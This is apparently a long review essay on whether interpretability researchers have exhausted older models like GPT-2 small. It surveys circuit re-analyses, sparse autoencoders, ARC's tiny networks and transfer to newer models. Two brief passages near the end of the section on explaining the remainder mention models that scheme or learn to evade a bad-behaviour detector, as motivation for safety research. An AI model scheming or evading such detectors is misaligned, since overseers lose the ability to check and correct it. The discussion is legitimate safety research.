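A large unexplained remainder is less informative. It would rule out exhaustion only if it contained something to discover, but some of it could be noise or trivial detail. It would fit abandonment and a method limit equally well, because it reflects U and not R. The size of the remainder also depends on what researchers measure. They might account for 95% of one behaviour without knowing what share of all the model's behaviours it makes up. They might also have an explanation that correctly predicts the model's output but is wrong about how the model produces it.

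The last test accounts for researchers choosing their own models. People who stay with an old model may be unusually skilled or have an unusually good idea, and people who move to a new one may be more ambitious or have better equipment. Comparing the two groups would therefore confuse differences between researchers with differences between models. To avoid this, the test assigns models at random and records how long everyone works, including those who find nothing. Dassow and colleagues did much the same with their anglers, who didn't choose which lake they fished.

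Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If findings arrive at random, 20 researcher-years at a yield of 0.51 would produce between 7 and 13 findings about two times in three. At a yield of 0.95, the range would be 15 to 23. An experiment of this size would therefore usually distinguish Model A's fourth-year yield from Model B's, but it could easily miss smaller differences.

Some of the assigned researchers would also have no interest in their model, and would probably work with less enthusiasm than volunteers. Many would need months to learn its tools and literature, so a short experiment would underestimate the yield. Judges would have to decide what counts as a finding, and they might judge work on the old model more harshly if they thought the model was out of date. AI agents could replace some of the researchers, since an organiser can assign them to any model and log all their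 work. But agents may find different things from human researchers, so their yield wouldn't necessarily show what people could still learn.

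## How much of an old model is still unexplained

By the strictest standards, nearly everything a language model does is still unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters, few enough to print on one page, and still doesn't fully understand it. It is harder to say whether the unexplained part of a language model is worth explaining.

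### Two ways to test an explanation

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes two tests in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One is to replace part of a model's activity with what the explanation predicts. Suppose a researcher claims that a group of units in GPT-2 small detects years. They can work out how a pure year detector would respond to each word, substitute those numbers for the real activity, and see how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, where lower is better. If the loss is 3.00 normally, 3.50 with the units switched off and 3.10 with the substitute, the explanation has recovered

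(3.50 − 3.10) / (3.50 − 3.00) = 0.8

or 80% of what the units contribute. If they also respond to page numbers and nobody has noticed, that would be part of the missing 20%.

In the other test, which is for circuits, researchers check that the behaviour survives when they knock out the rest of the model and disappears when they knock out the circuit. They knock out a component by replacing its output with an average, and the result depends heavily on which average they use. An average over sentences very like the test sentences still contains what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so components that are supposed to be knocked out still help the circuit. An average over ordinary text gives the circuit much less help.

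A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces some of the model's activity with activity from other sentences, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a head only records which name occurs twice, its activity on any other sentence that repeats the same name should work equally well.

According to Gao, the strongest measures that researchers can devise give every existing technique "a score of precisely zero", so they use weaker ones. The post doesn't list these measures or their results. A score of zero doesn't mean that researchers know nothing, because an explanation that is mostly right can still score zero on a strict enough test. But it would be hard to argue that researchers have nothing left to learn about a model when no explanation of it scores above zero on the hardest tests.

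Gao also sees a problem with incentives, because nobody wants to write a paper whose results look no more impressive than earlier ones. A researcher could spend a year revising the Mary-and-John circuit until it passed a stricter test, and the result would look to most readers like the 2022 circuit. Gao thinks the solution is for the field to value rigour more.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

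A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activity exactly. To find out how much the error matters, researchers can replace the real activity with the reconstruction and let the model continue. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., OpenAI, 2024) did this with GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

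The same autoencoder would have looked much better if measured by the percentage of loss recovered. That metric uses a model with the whole layer's activity switched off as its baseline. Switching off a layer ruins the model, so even a mediocre reconstruction recovers most of the loss. The comparison with training compute is more informative because the last small improvements in loss take the most compute and account for much of the difference between a good model and a mediocre one.

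The figure is from 2024, and a current autoencoder might do better. But the figure counts everything in the reconstruction as explained, even though nobody had checked what all 16 million features meant or worked out how the model computes them.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks researchers should study a model's own neurons instead. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer model designs both contributed to the change, so it doesn't measure progress on a fixed model.

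These numbers depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak responses count, as Cammarata acknowledges. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. A label saying that a neuron responds to the Titanic is useful, but it doesn't explain how earlier layers produce that response or what later layers do with it. Researchers could label every neuron in a model and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

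### Simpler circuits, but in new models

Gao's main evidence of progress is an OpenAI project described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, and the researchers could hope to trace them all.

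The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has two steps. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The explanation covers all 9 connections the circuit uses, but the circuit's four components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this explanation leaves out most of their connections.

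Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This supports their explanation more strongly than a good score on the original task, because they used it to predict a mistake that nobody had seen.

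The 26 attention heads in the Mary-and-John circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. Gao says the sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. But he acknowledges the comparison is awkward, since his team built new models to be easier to understand, whereas Wang and colleagues had to work with GPT-2 small as it was.

This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in existing models. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has, and they doubt sparse models will ever reach the frontier.

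Researchers have made a start on explaining existing models by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal activity and that of an ordinary model at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Two small tasks are too few to show that a sparse model can stand in for an old one.

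Single weights also look much harder to interpret in ordinary models than in weight-sparse ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. One of the ordinary models was the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, which researchers have been able to study for years.

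### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

If present methods could explain a whole language model, they should easily explain a very small network. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, offers a collection of such networks as a challenge. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs a simple task on a sequence of numbers.

ARC has worked longest on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number. These models read the sequence one number at a time and update a short list of internal values, h, after each one:

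h_new = ReLU(W·h + w·x)

Here x is the current input number, and W and w are learned weights. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the model's answer. A model with d internal values and n input numbers has d² + d + nd parameters.

| Numbers in sequence | Internal values | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
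| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | fully |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less fully |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | partly |

The smallest model only has to say which of two numbers is smaller. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand, in which the two internal values end up as

ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the sequence 3, 5, the values are 2 and 0. A positive first value means that the second number is larger, so the model picks the first position. The trained model does nearly the same thing, but it sometimes weights the two numbers slightly differently, by about 1 part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes when the numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

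ARC calls that calculation an explanation. It has to predict the model's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the model on examples. The more practical of ARC's two tests compares this prediction with random sampling, or running the model on many examples and counting the mistakes. The explanation should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation of the 10-parameter model easily meets this standard, because measuring such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of examples.

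ARC's standard for full understanding is harder to meet. It counts how much surprising information the explanation has to take from the weights, plus any surprise that remains about the accuracy. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative costs one bit, since it could have been either. The explanation of the smallest model costs about 40 bits:

- 14 for the signs and sizes of weights
- 4 for comparing how strongly the model weights the two numbers
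- 22 for two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

An explanation is complete if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training needed to produce the model. If the total is higher, the explanation still contains coincidences that a better one would account for. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

For this model, ARC could go through every case separately. The number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length, so this approach soon becomes impossible. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work, and did roughly as well as sampling.

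In the 432-parameter model, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 internal values represent. Several track the largest number so far with one position left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that is right 99% of the time. Explaining the trained model was much harder. The hand-built model has 22 internal values, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained model's values to them. Most of the 11 unexplained values are densely connected, and the errors in ARC's approximations add up.

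Other people have since made progress on the same model. One reader of the announcement found a formula that closely fits the activity of four of its internal values, but hadn't fully worked out how the weights produce it. Another reader, Keane, found that disabling almost any part of the model badly hurt its accuracy. Keane also described how the model's internal state follows a spiral that encodes positions in the sequence. When ARC asked for an estimate of the model's accuracy based on this, Keane reported getting close. Nobody seems to have published an estimate that meets the challenge.

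ARC's later work suggests that the obstacle is serious. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that beats sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the method depends on the networks having random weights, as a model does before training. To work on a trained model, it would have to keep track of the structure that training creates, which is what interpretability researchers want to explain. A contest that ARC launched in 2026 with the platform AIcrowd also starts with random networks, and its organizers call the problem for trained ones "remarkably hard".

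ARC's standard isn't the only reasonable one. *Competing with sampling* contrasts ARC's aim, a full understanding that an algorithm can use, with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek. A person could understand a model well enough to fix a fault in it without being able to calculate its accuracy. Still, GPT-2 small has about 290,000 times as many parameters as the model that ARC couldn't fully explain.

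### Whether the rest is worth explaining

Nanda thinks most of what is still unexplained in a model matters little for safety. He expects models to contain some readable structure along with many rules of thumb that each make a small difference in a few situations. If he is right, researchers would find the main structure first, and after that even better tools would mostly reveal trivial details.

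How much the unexplained mechanisms matter depends on how quickly importance drops off. Suppose a model has a million mechanisms, and researchers have explained the 1,000 most important. If the importance of the kth most important mechanism is proportional to 1/k, those 1,000 account for about 52% of the total. If it is proportional to 1/k², they account for 99.94%. In both cases, 99.9% of the mechanisms are unexplained. Nobody seems to have measured which is closer to the truth for a real language model.

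The GPT-4 result is some evidence that the unexplained part of a model isn't negligible, since losing whatever the autoencoder missed was equivalent to losing a great deal of training. Keane's observation also fits poorly with the idea that a few parts account for nearly all of a model's performance, although a network with 16 internal values has little room for unimportant parts. Neither result concerns safety, and a heuristic can be very useful for predicting text even if understanding it wouldn't help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous.

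A mechanism that almost never operates contributes almost nothing to average performance, but it could be the one that matters most. ARC gives the example of a dangerous event so rare that it never occurs during training. Researchers who rank mechanisms by their average effect would put the mechanism behind it near the bottom. Nanda could reply that searching for particular dangers is more efficient than explaining everything, and that works if researchers know what to look for.

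Gao makes two arguments for aiming at full understanding. First, when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, such as honest cooperation and scheming, examining the mechanism could show which is right faster than running many more behavioural tests. Second, future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, so developers need to know why a safety method works to judge whether it will keep working.

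One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of even one answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might invalidate it. The reader had also become less optimistic about the less demanding goal of a robust argument that falls short of proof, partly because models can compensate when researchers disable a component, as GPT-2 small did in the Mary-and-John study. But if researchers settle for partial explanations, their goal is no longer so different from Nanda's. The reader still wanted some of this work to continue, because it may carry over to very different AI systems.

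Another reader defended Gao by arguing that there is a limit to how well simpler methods can work. If developers use a detector of bad behaviour to improve a model, they also reward the model for evading the detector, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. This reader would call a line of research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, even if it looks very limited now. A third reader wanted to go back to single-layer models and understand them fully before moving on to two layers and then four.

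A mathematician asked whether a model's behavior on each kind of text might have a good explanation, even if no single explanation holds for all of them. If so, researchers could keep making valid findings about an old model indefinitely without ever fully explaining it. Gao and colleagues mention a bleaker possibility, that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, researchers could have learned nearly all they can from a model while most of it remained unexplained.

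Nevertheless, the evidence is hardest to reconcile with the idea that researchers have run out of things to find in older models. The clean circuits in sparse models and ARC's steady progress on part of its 432-parameter model suggest that there is more structure to find, at least in small networks. The lack of complete explanations fits best with a limit in current methods. ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter model a major research breakthrough, which strongly suggests that more hours with those methods would not be enough.

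Part of the shortfall may be due to a lack of attention. ARC thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. But explaining much of what is still unexplained in a large language model may also be of little value. The best test would be to explain some of the long tail in an old model and see whether that changes what people believe about the model's safety.

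## What researchers found when they returned to old models

The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small is a good test of whether researchers have exhausted an old model, because it is the most studied circuit in any language model, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Yet between 2023 and late 2026, researchers corrected parts of the original explanation, filled in others, and began to disagree about how the circuit responds to damage.

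### What the first account left open

Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 attention heads into seven classes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows:

- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".
- Induction heads use that information to detect that "John" has occurred before.
- Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition directly.
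- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) steer later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.
- Backup name-mover heads do the same if someone knocks out the name-mover heads.
- Negative name-mover heads push against "Mary".

Wang and colleagues speculated that the model has heads that push against the right answer because they help it hedge, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. They also found that the early heads send a "positional signal" about the repeated name, but they didn't work out what the signal represents.

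### Heads that push against the right answer

The negative heads made more sense once researchers looked beyond sentences about Mary and John. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these heads on ordinary text of the kind GPT-2 was trained on. The paper found that when earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head makes that word less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier parts predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

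To measure how much of the head this explains, they deleted everything it does except suppress copying. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from knocking out the head's direct effect on the output:

share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when nothing remains)

Suppressing words the model is about to copy accounts for 76.9% of the effect of attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. The head does the same thing on Mary-and-John sentences, where "Mary" is a word the model is about to copy. This finding came more from a new question than from a new tool. It also partly explains why the circuit keeps working when damaged. If researchers disable the name-mover heads, the negative heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

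### What the positional signal represents

Researchers could not explain the positional signal until they had sparse autoencoders for attention layers. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found three features in layer 5 that mattered for the task. All three responded to a repeated name but differed in whether its first occurrence came before or after the word "and". The signal therefore seemed to encode the name's position relative to "and", not its position counted in words.

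They then tested this without the autoencoders. They replaced the relevant layers' output with output from sentences that had different names and extra filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, where 0% is the preference that remains when those outputs are set to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

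The new method clearly made the difference here. Kissane and colleagues report that another team also found features related to "and" in this task and that Keith Wynroe had independently made related observations. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the 2022 study, co-supervised the project, so a fresh outlook is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The team used the same autoencoders to inspect all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They found only 14 that might have a single role, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. They also explained why the model has two induction heads in layer 5 that had looked redundant. One works mainly when at least two words in a row have occurred before, while the other needs only one repeated word. When the researchers shortened the repeated passage to a single word, the first head's induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the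 second still scored 0.43.

### Problems with the original test

Other researchers used existing methods to check the 2022 result more closely. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the full model's performance. They measured performance by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the right name's probability divided by the wrong name's.

Miller and colleagues found that this percentage depends heavily on choices that look like technicalities. Different reasonable ways of knocking out the rest of the model gave scores ranging from below zero to above 100%. Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. If researchers average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 2.25/2.5, or 90%. If they calculate a percentage for each sentence first, they get 75%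 and 150%, which average to 112.5%.

The scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but often not on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues concluded that the knockout method partly determines the circuit's intended task, since averages over similar sentences already give the circuit the information that a name comes next.

In November 2024, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the three-step procedure on sentences where it should fail (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*). They added "Mary was happy" to the usual sentence, between the trip to the store and the gift of the drink. Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that removes every repeated name has none left to output. In a harder version, "Mary" occurs three times.

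GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary", though less strongly. The surprise was that the 2022 circuit did better than the whole model:

| Sentence | Logit difference, full model | 2022 circuit | Circuit with added connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A logit difference of 2.12 means the model favoured "Mary" by about 8 to 1. The circuit favoured it by about 15 to 1, which is a bad sign, because a circuit is supposed to reproduce what the model does.

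Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the knockout procedure. In the original sentences, only the second "John" had an important connection to the heads that detect repetition, so the 2022 circuit left out connections to those heads from every other word. When the researchers tested this circuit on the new sentences, the heads could detect that "John" was repeated but not that "Mary" was, which effectively gave the circuit the name to avoid.

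They then found that the full model uses the same 26 heads, with 10 more connections for each repetition of "Mary". This supports the 2022 list of heads but not the simple procedure, because the model must somehow choose between two repeated names. One early head favours whichever name came first, which seems to be part of how the model chooses.

Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences on the full model and seen its performance drop, but they hadn't run the circuit on them. Nainani and colleagues largely used the 2022 methods, so somebody could have made this discovery two years earlier.

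### How the circuit copes with damage

The backup heads were still producing new results in 2026. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how little it matters to lose the three main name-mover heads. Knocking them out changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Their method looks for backups by knocking out each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them:

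backup score = effect without the main heads − effect with them

A head that matters only after the main ones are removed gets a high score. When the researchers compared a known backup with another randomly chosen head, the backup had the higher score about 94% of the time. An older measure did slightly better, at 97%, but it works only if researchers already know which names the model is choosing between.

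Up to this point, the researchers had mostly rediscovered known heads. But when they added the highest-scoring heads to an incomplete version of the circuit, a measure of what the circuit leaves out fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Completeness had been a weakness of the original study, so this is real progress, though the remaining gap is large.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Three months later, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that components like these don't switch on at all. They varied the strength of the main signal, λ, gradually instead of removing it. At λ = 1 the model is undamaged, and at λ = 0 the signal no longer favours either answer. They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

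E(λ) = own + γλ

If own is 1 and γ is −2, for example, the component contributes −1 in the undamaged model and +1 when the signal is gone. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the contribution rises only because the component had been counteracting the main signal, and that effect disappears with the signal. A researcher who tested only those two points might instead think the component had started compensating for the damage.

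Their evidence comes mostly from four newer models judging whether statements are true. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven had a negative γ. The other three didn't, so some heads may behave more like the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe. An earlier systematic study had concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Four years after Wang and colleagues first described the backup heads, researchers still disagree about what these heads do in an undamaged model.

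### A familiar circuit as a testing ground

Much of the other recent work on this circuit used it to test a method and was therefore unlikely to reveal much about GPT-2. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) checked a new way of tracing information against the published connections between the circuit's heads. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tested a new measurement method and reproduced the known backup behaviour.

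*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) is more of a mixed case. It looked for internal signs that GPT-2 small is about to get a sentence wrong, which is a new question about the model. But the researchers also chose the task for convenience, because answers are easy to score, the model gets some right and some wrong, and earlier findings exist for comparison.

The circuit is now so famous that it is becoming less useful as a test, because an AI agent that appears to discover it may only be recalling it. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit and correctly named two of its name-mover heads, although it wrongly credited the research to Anthropic.

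A small, familiar model also allows experiments that would take too much computation on larger ones. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They replaced the output of a set of heads with the output those heads produced on another sentence, then checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences, about 34 million tests in total.

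GPT-2 small needed three heads. A further search of all 144 heads found that no single head or pair was enough. This doesn't contradict the list of 26 heads, because three can be enough to carry the finished answer even if many more help compute it. The search turned a plausible claim about the circuit into one that the researchers checked exhaustively, at least for these sentences.

### Other returns to GPT-2

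Some researchers have changed GPT-2 to make it easier to study. Like almost all transformers, it uses layer normalisation, which repeatedly rescales the model's internal activity x:

y = g × (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + b

Here g and b are learned numbers. The division complicates interpretability because each component's effect then depends on all the others. If the rest of the model doubles the standard deviation, a component that adds 2 to the activity has half as much influence after rescaling.

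*Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, an ICLR 2026 paper, showed that a little further training can remove every layer normalisation step from all the GPT-2 models, including the 1.5-billion-parameter version, whose prediction error rose by only 0.03. Researchers had known that layer normalisation makes training more stable, but understood little about its role in a finished model. Models of this type now appear to do almost as well without it.

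The change lets researchers use a common technique to calculate each component's direct effect on the output exactly, without an approximation. Another technique, which estimates the effect of swapping activity between sentences, didn't become significantly more accurate. The further training also changes the weights, so researchers have to check that anything they find in the new versions also holds in the original GPT-2.

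Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* returned to GPT-2 small using a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that replaces the feed-forward layers with more readable features. Goodfire tested it on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should finish with a later year. A 2023 study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that neurons in the feed-forward layers suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

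Some of the transcoder's features promoted large numbers, as the researchers expected. Others related to whether a number was odd or even, which surprised them. But some features behaved differently from the neurons in the 2023 study. One promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote "62" even when the war had started in 1790.

It isn't clear whether these differences come from GPT-2 or from the transcoder. Goodfire chose the features from a single sentence and picked the clearest ones by hand. The transcoder was also an imperfect substitute, with 59% accuracy at predicting words. The differences are weaker evidence of something new in the model than the result on "and", which Kissane and colleagues confirmed without their new tool.

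### Small networks that researchers explained several times

Researchers have also kept revising their explanations of networks much simpler than GPT-2. Popular examples are networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In 2023, Nanda and others reported that a small network trained to do this on a 113-hour clock turned each number into an angle and used trigonometry to add the angles.

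Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that this was one case of a more general procedure. They trained networks to combine two operations from a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. The network had to predict the single rearrangement with the same effect. They concluded that it

1. turns the rearrangements a and b into grids of numbers (matrices), ρ(a) and ρ(b);
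2. multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined rearrangement;
3. gives each possible answer c a score, the sum of the diagonal of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is highest when c is the right answer.

Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output, and removing the rest did not hurt its performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They plotted the neurons' values before the ReLU step and saw that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, here a set of rearrangements that share some property, such as putting object 5 first.

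In one of their examples, a neuron adds two numbers between −4 and 4, one for each rearrangement. The sum is zero if and only if the combined rearrangement puts object 5 first. The network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices by using 25 checks like this, one for each object in each position.

The disagreement arose when researchers looked more closely at a network with a single hidden layer, trained on a task that mathematicians understand completely. Stander and colleagues report that it took extensive effort to work out why the two teams had interpreted the same data differently. They concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an explanation, even in a setting this simple.

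In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then proposed another description and tested it with mathematical proofs. They did part of the work in the MATS programme, with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, so funders sometimes pay for a third study of a toy network.

Researchers also revised the explanation of modular addition after finding that some networks use a different method from the one Nanda's team had described. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that both kinds of network place each number on a circle. "Clock" networks then add the two angles, which requires multiplying the numbers' coordinates, while "pizza" networks add the coordinates instead.

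*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that the two have more in common than this suggests. In a pizza network saved from earlier research, some neurons responded to numbers spaced about four apart. One such neuron can't identify the answer alone, but a group of neurons with different spacings can. The Chinese remainder theorem uses a similar idea. If a whole number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8.

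These networks are an imperfect comparison for a fixed model like GPT-2, because most of the teams trained new copies, and Chughtai and colleagues found that the details vary with the random starting weights. The later papers also describe the same behaviour in more general terms, which is a different kind of progress from finding a new one. But the networks are small enough that researchers might have expected to finish explaining them in 2023.

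### New curve detectors in a 2014 image model

InceptionV1 is a larger model with a similar history. Around 2020, researchers at OpenAI closely studied neurons in its early layers that respond to curves facing in particular directions. Ten years after the model came out, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, a newer method, on the same layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some neurons that respond to several things into simpler features.

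### How far this counts against exhaustion

There was clearly more to learn about the Mary-and-John circuit after 2022, even though it had already been the subject of an unusually detailed study. Far fewer people have studied the many other things GPT-2 small does, so there is probably more to find elsewhere in the model. It would be easier to believe that nothing was left to find if researchers had returned repeatedly with better tools and only confirmed the original account.

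Some of the later findings depended on methods that weren't available earlier. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers the idea that the positional signal depends on "and", and finding InceptionV1's missing curve detectors also took a new method. Other findings could have come sooner, since Nainani and colleagues mostly needed to use different sentences, and Stander and colleagues needed to look more closely at the neurons. Both a lack of methods and a lack of attention therefore seem to have limited what researchers knew about old models.

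The successful returns show that there was something left to find in old models. It is harder to tell whether the yield per hour of work stayed high, because nobody recorded the hours and researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

The later findings may also be less valuable. The 2022 study described a whole circuit, while some later studies settled details, such as the role of "and", that would matter little to a company trying to make a model safe. The most useful lessons for safety may be about methods. Miller et al. and Nainani et al. both showed how a standard test can give a misleading score, a problem that could affect research on any model. They found it by studying a circuit that people already knew well enough to notice when a score looked wrong.

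Researchers chose most of these models because they were already famous. The models had published circuits for comparison, and GPT-2 also had many ready-made tools. A forgotten model of the same age might contain as much to discover, but the first few researchers to return to it would probably make slower progress.

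## Whether findings on old models hold for new ones

There is plenty left to find in GPT-2 small, but people who want to make future AI safe may still have good reason to study something else. Their argument goes like this:

1. The aim of safety research is to make future AI systems safe.
2. The newest models resemble those systems more than older models do.
3. Findings about old models often don't hold in newer ones.
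4. Researchers should therefore study the newest models.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind makes much of this case.

The first premise is true of most safety researchers, though some work on harm from models already in use. The second is true on the whole, but the newest models may not closely resemble future systems. The DeepMind team expects future models to differ from today's in many ways, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that the basic design may be different. Findings about the newest model would then also have to hold across a big change. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

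### Methods, mechanisms and locations

Some kinds of finding transfer to other models, meaning they also hold there, much better than others. The work on copy suppression in GPT-2 small produced findings about a method (researchers could explain an attention head by deleting everything it does except one thing), a mechanism (the model suppresses words it is about to copy), and a location (head 10.7 does this).

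Researchers have had few chances to test which findings transfer between models. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the vast majority of work on models' internal mechanisms has covered three broad families: one older type of image model, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. They consider it an open question how far the conclusions apply to other models. Methods have a somewhat better record of transferring. They also cite research that carried methods over from transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most current language models, to a very different design.

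Locations transfer worst. The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 10.7 to do the same job in another model. The layer could still be similar. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this on heads that look back at the previous word, one of the seven classes in the Mary-and-John circuit. For each head, Trott calculated

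R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i,i−1) is the weight that the head gives to the previous word when the model processes word i of an n-word sentence. The weights for each word add up to 1. If a head gives the previous word weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a four-word sentence, R is 0.8.

Trott compared four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each from a different random starting point. In all of them, heads that attend to the previous word tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion words and word fragments. One curve fitted to every run accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous word. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads became more specialised.

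The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, with little consistency across model sizes. These were easy conditions for transfer, since every model had the same basic design and training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

Mechanisms are harder to judge, because two models can do the same thing in partly different ways. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where similar training always produces the same circuits, from weak universality, where models share principles but implement them differently. They found evidence for the weak version in small networks trained to work out the result of one rearrangement followed by another. The circuits varied between training runs, which is a reason not to generalise from a single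 network.

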